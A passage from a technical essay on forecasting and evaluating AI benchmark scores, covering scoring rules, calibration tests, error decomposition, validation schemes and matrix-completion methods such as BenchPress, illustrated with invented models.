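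That calculation overstates the dependence. A hit shows only that an error was small enough, not its size or direction, so normally distributed errors with a correlation of 0.5 produce hits with a correlation of only about 0.16. The 20 forecasts then count as about 12 independent ones. The normal approximation gives a probability of 1.5%, but it is unreliable for so few forecasts. Adding up the exact probabilities gives about 4%. On either assumption, the record is still suspicious, but much less so than it first seemed.

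Evaluators face the same problem with related test questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, examined DROP, a reading test that asks several questions about each passage. Accounting for the links between questions on the same passage roughly tripled the standard error of a model's score.

Birch-1 accounts for four of the nine misses. Without it, the record would be 10 hits out of 15, and a calibrated forecaster would do that badly about 16% of the time even if the forecasts were independent. Removing the worst model after seeing the results isn't a fair test, but it shows how much the case against the forecaster depends on one release. With errors correlated at 0.5, a calibrated forecaster would miss at least four of five benchmarks on a given model about 4% of the time. The chance of this happening on at least one of four models is about 16%, so one surprising model doesn't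 prove that the prior was bad.

### Scores for probability forecasts

A scoring rule turns a forecast and its result into one number, so we can compare forecasters. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) describes three common ones. All three are penalties, so a lower score is better, although some writers reverse the sign.

The Brier score is for yes-or-no forecasts. If p is the stated probability and y is 1 for yes and 0 for no, it is

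$$(p-y)^2$$

Forecast A gave a 55% chance that Alder-4 would score at least 80% on Fern. Alder-4 scored 60%, so Forecast A's penalty is 0.55², or 0.30. Forecast B gave a 23% chance, so its penalty is 0.05.

The logarithmic score also works for full distributions. If f(y) is the probability density that the forecaster gave to the actual result, it is

$$-\ln f(y)$$

On the logit scale, forecast A's density at 60% was 0.152, which gives a penalty of 1.88. Forecast B's density was 0.432, which gives a penalty of 0.84. The result was 2.8 times as likely under B as under A, and the difference in penalties, about 1.05, is the logarithm of that ratio.

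The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, compares F with a step that jumps from 0 to 1 at the actual result. It squares the gap between the two and adds it up over every possible score:

$$\int \bigl(F(x)-\mathbf{1}\{y\le x\}\bigr)^2\,dx$$

The CRPS also equals the average distance between a random draw from the forecast and the result, minus half the average distance between two random draws from the forecast. This gives 1.09 − 0.36 = 0.73 logits for forecast A and 0.25 logits for forecast B. For a single-number forecast, the CRPS is the size of the error.

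### Why honest probabilities score best

All three scores are proper, which means that forecasters get the lowest expected penalty by stating the probabilities they believe. For the Brier score, this takes one line of algebra. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability q but states p, the expected penalty is

$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q)$$

The forecaster can't change the last term, and the first is zero only when p equals q. Someone who believes 70% and says so has an expected penalty of 0.21. Saying 90% instead raises it to 0.25.

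Some natural-looking scores don't reward forecasters for reporting what they believe. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021) gives the example of scoring by the absolute difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 or 0). A forecaster who believes 70% has an expected penalty of 0.42 for saying 70% but only 0.30 for saying 100%, so this score rewards exaggeration. Counting correct yes-or-no calls is no better for checking confidence, because 51% and 99% both count as yes.

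Waghmare and Ziegel note that proper scores may rank two imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data. The logarithmic score has no upper limit, so one confident mistake can outweigh many good forecasts. Paleka and colleagues also show that if some outcomes are recorded wrongly, a forecaster may get a better logarithmic score by keeping probabilities away from 0% and 100% than by stating the true ones. Because of these differences, a filed forecast should name its score in advance and, for the CRPS, specify whether it uses logits or percentage points.

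### Good calibration without useful forecasts

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated just by repeating the base rate, which is how often an event happens overall. Paleka and colleagues imagine 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecaster who gives each a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated. A second forecaster gives 10% to each of five favourites, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to each of the rest. The second is less well calibrated, since 20% of the favourites won, not 10%, but obviously knows more. The second also gets a better Brier score, with an average penalty of about 0.0085 compared with 0.0099 for the first.

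Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, separate these two qualities by splitting the average Brier score into three parts:

$$\text{Brier} = \text{calibration error}-\text{refinement}+\bar{o}(1-\bar{o})$$

They calculate these by grouping forecasts with similar probabilities. Calibration error is the average squared difference between a group's stated probability and the share of its events that happened. Refinement measures how much the groups' event rates differ from the overall rate, ō, so it is higher for a forecaster who can tell likely events from unlikely ones. The last term depends only on the questions.

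One study tested AI forecasters on 1,499 questions about subjects such as politics, markets and court cases. The answer was yes for about 29% of them. Forecasting 29% every time would have given zero calibration error, zero refinement and a Brier score of about 0.207. GPT-5 Mini had a smaller calibration error than GPT-5 (0.015 against 0.018), so comparing calibration alone would have favored it, but GPT-5 had the better Brier score (0.149 against 0.155) because its refinement was higher.

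A forecaster of benchmark scores could likewise pass the percentile check without knowing anything about the new model, by filing the full spread of recent models' scores for every release. *ScoringBench* (2026) therefore reports the percentile check together with sharpness, a measure of how narrow the forecast distributions are. If forecasts like A and forecasts like B both proved calibrated over many releases, those like A would be more useful because they are narrower.

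Brier scores are comparable only between people who answered the same questions. A forecaster who knows only the base rate has an expected Brier score of 0.25 on questions where the base rate is 50%, but less than 0.05 where it is 5%.

### Splitting a miss into its parts

A forecast's bad score doesn't show what caused the error. Alder-4 scored 60%, or 0.41 in logits, while forecast A predicted 1.47, a miss of −1.06. That prediction depended on a capability estimate of 155 and a lab offset of +0.72, and either could have been wrong.

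Once the model has scores on other benchmarks, the forecaster can check the capability estimate against a new estimate that leaves out Fern. If the new estimate used only the Fern score, the curve would fit that score exactly, and the whole miss would look like an error in the capability estimate. The essay *A benchmark is a sensor* estimates Epoch AI's index with Epoch's public code, which a forecaster could also use to refit the index without one benchmark.

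Suppose Alder-4's other scores imply a capability of 152. Fern has a slope of 0.15, so those three points account for 0.45 logits of the miss.

To check the lab offset, the forecaster needs other recent models from Alder. Suppose there are two, and their residuals on Fern average +0.31. Partial pooling gives that average a weight of 0.82, for a new offset of +0.25. Alder-4 should stay out of this calculation, since otherwise its own luck would count as part of the lab's offset. The miss then splits as follows:

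| Part of the miss | Calculation | Logits |
|---|---|---:|
| Capability estimate | 0.15 × (152 − 155) | −0.45 |
| Lab offset | 0.25 − 0.72 | −0.47 |
| Remainder | 0.41 − 0.30 − 0.25 | −0.14 |
| Total | 0.41 − 1.47 | −1.06 |

The 0.30 in the remainder is the curve's prediction for a capability of 152. The remainder includes the model's own deviation, chance variation in the test and any error in the curve.

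Without the two other Alder models, the forecaster could separate out only the capability error. The remaining gap of −0.61 could come from the lab or from this model alone. Under forecast A's assumptions, there was little uncertainty left about the lab's offset, so only about 18% of the gap should be attributed to an error in that offset. A forecaster who had doubted that the offset would persist should attribute more of the gap to the lab.

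The new capability estimate also has errors, and their size depends on which scores go into it. *A benchmark is a sensor* calculates that a score of 50% on FrontierMath Tier 4 implies an ECI of 161.6, give or take 0.75, while a score of 95% implies 176, give or take 4. The essay warns against trusting the exact figures, because the calculation assumes that scores scatter equally at every level. Still, a few scores near 100% will provide little evidence of whether the original capability estimate was right.

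### Patterns across several misses

One split miss is an anecdote, but similar errors across many releases can identify a fault. The forecaster should average signed errors, keeping the plus and minus signs, because the size alone doesn't show whether forecasts were too high or too low. Dividing each error by the standard deviation of its forecast makes wide and narrow forecasts comparable. These are the patterns to look for:

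| Pattern | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| One model beats its forecasts on most benchmarks | Its capability estimate was too low |
| One lab's models keep missing in the same direction on one benchmark | The lab offset was wrong or has changed |
| Every lab's models miss in the same direction on one benchmark | The benchmark's difficulty or slope was wrong |
| A whole generation beats its forecasts | The forecaster expected progress to be too slow |
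| Errors grow as models get stronger than the cohort | The curve doesn't hold beyond the tested range |
| Misses go in both directions in every group | The intervals were too narrow |

Birch-1 fits the first pattern. It scored above the forecast interval on four benchmarks, and a single error in its capability estimate would explain all four misses. Separate lab offsets could also explain them, but only if every offset were positive. Birch was the only lab outside the cohort, so we can't tell from the record whether the problem was specific to this model or common to new labs.

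Checking many groups for bias will often turn up an apparent one by chance. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster tests five labs, three generations and two levels of distance from the cohort. If the ten tests were independent, the chance of at least one result with p < 0.05 would be 40%. Holm's method corrects for this by requiring the smallest of the ten p-values to be below 0.005, with gradually looser limits for the others. *evalci* (2026) describes software that compares model evaluations and applies such corrections to every comparison, including those that a user might not report.

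Checking the record after every release creates a similar problem. With an ordinary 5% test after each of 20 results, a calibrated forecaster would fail at least once about a quarter of the time. Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, developed tests that remain valid however often the record is checked. Evidence against calibration accumulates in an e-value, whose reciprocal is a conservative p-value, so an e-value of 20 corresponds to a p-value of 0.05. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) applies these tests to economic forecasts and notes that they can show when miscalibration began. For benchmark forecasts, an e-value that starts rising steadily with one generation of models would suggest that something changed then.

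### Forecasts with and without the lab's record

To compare paired forecasts like A and B over many releases, the forecaster subtracts one forecast's penalty from the other's for each release and averages the differences. Both forecasts are scored against the same result, so a surprise that raises both penalties partly cancels out. Miller recommends paired differences for the same reason when two models answer the same questions. In one of his examples, where the models' question scores have a correlation of 0.5, pairing reduces the variance of the difference by a third.

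Forecast B scored 1.05 higher than forecast A on Alder-4's result, using the logarithmic score. If A's assumptions were right, A would still outscore B by an average of 0.43 per result, with a standard deviation of about 0.70. The forecaster would need about 21 independent results for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference, three times as many as it would take for the odds to reach 20 to 1 in A's favour on average. Most labs' offsets are probably smaller than the one invented for Alder, so a real comparison would need more results.

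Paired forecasts also let the forecaster test A after every release. For each result, the forecaster calculates how many times as likely it was under B as under A, then multiplies these ratios together to get an e-value. Alder-4's result contributes a factor of 2.8. If A's stated probabilities are right, the chance that the product ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The calculation should use only one benchmark per release, unless the forecaster also filed how the errors on different benchmarks are correlated.

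### How many releases it takes to find a bias

Suppose a forecaster's predictions are too low by five percentage points on average. Miller's sample-size formula, which he derived for comparing two models, can be adapted to estimate how many releases would reveal this:

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

Here δ is the bias and σ is the standard deviation of the forecast errors. The two constants correspond to a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real bias. The formula assumes that releases are independent and that the bias stays the same.

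The number of releases the forecaster needs depends mostly on σ. If errors are normally distributed, the median error that Zeng and Papailiopoulos found with one seed score corresponds to a standard deviation of about 14 points, so the forecaster needs 62 releases. With five seed scores, leaving out the revealed scores, the standard deviation would be about 9.5 points for models with 25 known scores each, so the forecaster would need about 29 releases.

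With σ at 14 points and errors correlated at 0.5, forecasting five benchmarks per release instead of one reduces the number of releases needed to find a bias from 62 to 37. Hundreds of benchmarks would reduce it only to 31, because the forecasts all share the error in the model's capability estimate. Finding a bias that affects only one lab would take 37 releases from that lab, or more than six years at six releases a year, and the lab's offset would probably have changed by then.

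The invented record covers only four releases, with five benchmarks each. By the same formula, a bias would have to be about 15 points for the forecaster to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

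## How can a forecaster use the record without relying on it too much?

Filed forecasts build up too slowly to reveal most biases in time, so a forecaster should first test the method on past releases by hiding some known scores, predicting them and measuring the error. The measured error depends heavily on which scores the forecaster hides.

### Leaving out whole labs and generations

The easiest test of a forecasting method is to hide scores at random from the table and have the method predict them. This usually overstates how well the method will do at a launch, because the table still contains the target model's other scores, its siblings' scores and the scores of later models.

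Seeing scores from the same lab's other models can, by itself, make a forecast's error much smaller. In the invented example, lab offsets on the benchmark Fern have a variance of 0.36, and each model's own deviation has a variance of 0.16. Suppose the forecaster knows every model's capability exactly and hides the Fern score of one of Alder's four earlier models. The other three scores reduce the variance in Alder's offset to about 0.05, so the typical error is √(0.05 + 0.16), or about 0.45 logits. If the forecaster hides all four scores, the typical error is √(0.36 + 0.16), or about 0.72 logits. For a model expected to score 50%, those errors equal about 11 and 18 points. A forecaster who based intervals on the test that hides scores at random would therefore make them more than a third too narrow for a new lab's first model.

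A leave-one-lab-out test hides every model from one lab, predicts their scores from the other labs' models, and repeats this for each lab. It suits forecasts for a lab that has no record yet. For the next model from a familiar lab, the forecaster needs a leave-one-generation-out test, which hides every model released after a chosen date, whichever lab made it. The forecaster predicts the next generation, then moves the date forward and repeats. The method has to estimate everything, including the benchmarks' difficulties and the size of the lab offsets, from data available before the date.

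A forecaster can check whether the lab's record helps by running the generation test with and without the lab offset. If the offset reduces the error on random gaps but not on new generations, the offset probably doesn't persist from one generation to the next.

The choice of test can also change which method looks best. Zeng and Papailiopoulos compared BenchPress with the observational scaling laws of Ruan and colleagues by hiding random scores and predicting them. BenchPress had a median error of 4.63 points, compared with 5.94 for the better of two adaptations of the older method. But Zeng and Papailiopoulos acknowledge that the older method is better suited to predicting a stronger model from weaker ones alone, which is close to what a generation test measures. Similarly, the regression did well when tested on randomly chosen models but badly on stronger ones.

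These tests produce few independent results. The BenchPress table covers 13 labs, so leaving out one lab at a time gives 13 results, three of them from labs with a single model. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos left out the newest 17 models to choose the number of components, they still gave their predictor two thirds of each of those models' scores, so the test resembles a forecast made well after launch.

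### Continuity or a break

Partial pooling gave Alder an offset of +0.72 logits on Fern, but that offset might not survive until Alder-4. One way to allow for this is to mix two forecasts:

$$p(\text{score}) = w\,p_{\text{continuity}}(\text{score}) + (1-w)\,p_{\text{break}}(\text{score})$$

Under continuity, the old offset persists in full, as in forecast A. Under a break, the old offset says nothing about the new one, which could be anything within the usual spread between labs, as in forecast B. Suppose the forecaster gives continuity a weight w of 70%. These are the quantiles:

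| Forecast | 5% | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Continuity (A) | 61% | 66% | 74% | 81% | 87% | 91% | 92% |
| Break (B) | 34% | 42% | 54% | 68% | 79% | 86% | 90% |
| Mixture | 47% | 56% | 69% | 79% | 86% | 90% | 92% |

The mixture's median is only two points below forecast A's, but its 5% quantile is 14 points lower. The chance of a score below 50% rises from 1% to 6%. The upper quantiles hardly change, because losing a favourable offset would mostly lower Alder's score. For a lab with an unfavourable offset, the mixture would lengthen the upper tail instead.

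Cutting the offset to 70% of its size would lower forecast A's centre without widening the forecast, and the 5% quantile would be 55%, still well above the mixture's 47%. A forecaster who uses the mixture shouldn't also cut the offset in case it doesn't persist, because the break case already covers that possibility.

The 70% weight is invented. A forecaster could start from how often offsets persisted from one generation to the next in past tests, then lower the weight if the lab has changed its leadership or training method. With a weight of 50%, the median would be 76% and the 5% quantile would be 41%.

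Results also change the weight. Alder-4's score of 60% fell below the 5th percentile of forecast A, but it would fall at about the 13th percentile of the mixture. That score was 2.8 times as likely under a break as under continuity, so the probability that Alder's offset had persisted drops from 70% to about 45%, though one result can't settle the question.

### Updating on the first scores

Go back to the days before Alder-4's Fern score is known, and suppose its first result on another benchmark implies a capability of 159, with a standard deviation of 2. The forecaster's earlier estimate was 155, with a standard deviation of 3. If the two errors are independent, weighting each estimate by the inverse of its variance, as in partial pooling, gives

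$$C=\frac{155/3^2+159/2^2}{1/3^2+1/2^2}\approx157.8$$

The new standard deviation is 1/√(1/9 + 1/4), or about 1.7. The forecast for Fern without a lab offset rises from 68% to 76%, and its 80% interval moves from 42–86% to 55–90%. The interval is still wide because the first result provides little information about Alder-4's residual on Fern. Applying the continuity-or-break mixture to the new capability estimate gives a median of 85% and an 80% interval of 68–92%.

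A standard deviation of 2 points assumes that the first result is informative. It fits a benchmark with a slope of 0.2 and residuals of 0.4 logits, since 0.4/0.2 = 2. If the first benchmark had Fern's slope of 0.15 and residuals of 0.72 logits, the standard deviation would be 4.8 points, and the forecast without an offset would rise only to 71%.

The result may also overstate the model's capability. If Alder had run four equally informative benchmarks and published only the best result relative to that capability, the overstatement would average about 2 points, and subtracting them would lower the forecast from 76% to 72%. Alder may also have a favourable lab offset on the first benchmark. The forecaster should subtract the expected offset before calculating capability, or part of the lab's specialisation will count as general strength.

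### BenchPress on 27 new releases

Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested seed scores on 27 new releases and reported median errors of 9.20 points with one seed score, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten. They chose the period, from DeepSeek-R1 to GPT-5.1, before looking at the errors, and each model has more than 20 known scores. They had from 23 earlier models for fitting, in the case of DeepSeek-R1, to 59 for GPT-5.1.

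These figures count revealed scores as perfect predictions, so they understate the error most for the larger seed sets. Grok 3 Beta, for example, has only 21 known scores, so its reported error of 0.5 points with ten seeds is the smallest of eleven real errors and gives almost no information about the error of a typical prediction.

The distortion is smaller for models with many known scores. GPT-5 has 67, so with ten revealed, the reported median is the 24th smallest of 57 real errors, whereas the true median is the 29th. If the real errors are roughly normal, a forecaster can correct for this. The last three columns below show estimates corrected this way, in percentage points. They are not published results.

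| Model | Known scores | Reported error, ten seeds | Hidden scores only, one seed | Five seeds | Ten seeds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79 | 5.7 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 67 | 4.2 | 14 | 5 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65 | 4.2 | 7 | 6 | 5 |

For a model with 34 known scores, the median among the 27, the same correction changes the overall error to about 6 points with five seeds and 4.5 with ten. The first few seeds still help a lot, but going from five to ten seems to reduce the error by about a quarter, compared with almost half in the reported figures.

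Besides using random seeds, the test was easier than forecasting at launch because its cutoff applied to models' release dates, not to when their scores were published. The table may therefore include older models' scores that nobody had published when the target model was released.

A forecaster who can test the new model can choose which benchmarks to use as seeds. Zeng and Papailiopoulos searched for the most informative ones and chose GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, Codeforces ratings, MMLU-Pro and ARC-AGI-1. With those five, the median error over their whole table was 3.93 points. Restricting the choice to cheap benchmarks raised it only to 4.55. Both sets did clearly better than random ones, but the researchers picked them using the same table on which they measured the error, and again counted known scores as perfect predictions. They advise repeating the search whenever the table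 changes.

Among earlier models, the more recent ones give better predictions for new releases, as the comparison of the oldest and middle thirds of the table showed. A forecaster with limited time should probably add models from the past few months before filling in results for models from two years ago.

### Which predictions to trust

Prediction errors vary widely around the median, so BenchPress also estimates the likely error of each prediction. A small neural network learns to do this from the sizes of past errors, using two kinds of evidence. The first is how much the results of alternative prediction methods differ. The second is how much relevant data the table has, such as how many scores it includes for the model and the benchmark and whether it contains a close match for either.

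Zeng and Papailiopoulos found a median error of 1.83 points for the 20% of predictions that the network rated most reliable, 2.51 for the top 40% and 3.10 for the top 60%. Some of these predictions may be accurate but not very useful, because benchmarks on which all models score about the same are easier to predict, and the network uses the spread of scores as evidence of reliability. A forecaster can find out what BenchPress adds by comparing its error on the trusted predictions with the error from guessing each benchmark's average.

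BenchPress turns the estimated risk into an interval by checking it against other hidden scores. For each one, it divides the actual error by the estimated risk r. If q is the 90th percentile of these ratios, the 90% interval around a predicted score ŝ is

$$\hat{s}\pm q\,r$$

These intervals are about 27 points wide, or 13.5 points either side of the prediction. Someone who had seen only the 4.63-point median error might expect much narrower intervals. The 80% intervals are about 20 points wide. In a separate test on 23 benchmarks, 80% intervals contained almost exactly 80% of the hidden scores. The median width of those intervals fell from 32 to 23 points as the number of known scores on the benchmark rose from 5 to 20.

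That is good calibration for gaps in an existing table. It will hold for a launch only if launch errors are similar to errors on random gaps, and they are probably larger. A forecaster could instead calculate q from the errors in a generation test, though a few generations would give only a rough value.

### Newer ways to fill in the table

BenchPress uses only scores. The method in *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* also uses models' stored answers. It first converts each question and answer into a list of numbers that represents its content. It then measures how alike two models i and j are by comparing every answer from one with every answer from the other:

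$$A_{ij}=\frac{\sum_{q,r}k_Q(q,r)\,k_R(x_{iq},x_{jr})}{\sum_{q,r}k_Q(q,r)}$$

Here q is a question that model i answered, r is one that model j answered, and the x terms are their answers. The function k_R measures how similar two answers are, and k_Q gives more weight to answers to similar questions. The method can therefore compare two models even if they never answered the same question. To predict a missing score, it starts from the same averages as BenchPress and adjusts them using the five most similar models that took the test. The adjustment excludes all other models by the target's developer, so the method can't simply copy one of their scores.

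The researchers tested it on two public collections, HELM and Every Eval Ever, with half of the model-test pairs hidden. These are the average errors on the missing scores, in percentage points:

| Collection | BenchPress's method | Stored answers | Both combined |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| HELM, 93 models | 10.5 | 10.4 | 10.0 |
| HELM, 10 models | 13.9 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Every Eval Ever, 45 models | 9.6 | 7.0 | 6.9 |
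| Every Eval Ever, 10 models | 10.9 | 8.1 | 8.1 |

Stored answers helped most when there were few models to learn from. On HELM with all 93 models, the combined method's advantage over BenchPress's method wasn't statistically significant. On Every Eval Ever with all 45 models, the combined method did better on all 16 tests. The errors in these comparisons are averages, which a few large misses raise, so they aren't comparable with BenchPress's median error of 4.63 points.

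The paper acknowledges that its gaps were random, while real gaps depend on the developer, the release date and how well people expect a model to do. Leaving out the developer's other models therefore removes one source of false confidence, but does not remove the false confidence that comes from selective reporting. Most large public leaderboards publish only scores, so outsiders often won't have the answers this method needs.

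In *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model*, Saha, Feitelberg and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network, MatrixFormer, on over a million artificial tables with missing entries. It can fill in a real table without further training. In some of the artificial tables, whether an entry was missing depended on its value, as it would if labs withheld bad scores. That might make the network less sensitive to selective reporting, but the artificial patterns may not match what labs do.

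MatrixFormer's results on benchmark scores are mixed. It explained more of the variation than kernel ridge regression, an established method, on two collections of scores (including an early version of the BenchPress table) but less on two others. It gives the full probability distribution a forecaster wants for each missing score, but Saha and colleagues leave the evaluation of those distributions to future work. A forecaster should treat them as untested until someone checks their calibration.

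### When to run the benchmark

Whether a prediction is good enough depends on the decision. Suppose Alder must add costly safeguards if Alder-4 passes 80% on Fern. After the first result, and without correcting for selection, the mixture gives a 70% chance that it will. If Alder would add the safeguards without further testing, there is a 30% chance that they are unnecessary. A $3,000 test that settles the question is then worth running if the safeguards would cost more than $10,000. If the forecast were 99%, the safeguards would have to cost more than $300,000 for the test to be worth running.

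BenchPress correctly predicted which of two models scored higher in 92.1% of pairs whose true scores differed by at least five points, but in 83.8% of all pairs without a tie. If two predicted scores are close and the choice between the models matters, it is safer to test both.

A forecaster who needs only a rough score can sometimes run just part of a benchmark. In the stored-answers research, each model answered eight questions from every test in a collection. The average score on those questions differed from the full score by 9.2 points on HELM and 8.1 on Every Eval Ever. Combining that average with the prediction from stored answers reduced the errors to 7.3 and 5.0 points.

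Prediction is least suitable for a model unlike any in the table. Zeng and Papailiopoulos say BenchPress can't reliably predict such a model's scores, and a lab's first model built with a new training method could easily be one. They also point out that running a benchmark, unlike predicting its score, can show where a model fails and whether it may have seen the test data.

Skipping tests also makes later forecasts less reliable. If evaluators fill the table with predictions instead of results, they get no new evidence from the newest models for forecasting the next ones, and a lab's scores could depart from their earlier pattern for several releases before anyone notices. Evaluators can limit this problem by fully testing a few models from each generation, including some whose scores they think they can already predict.
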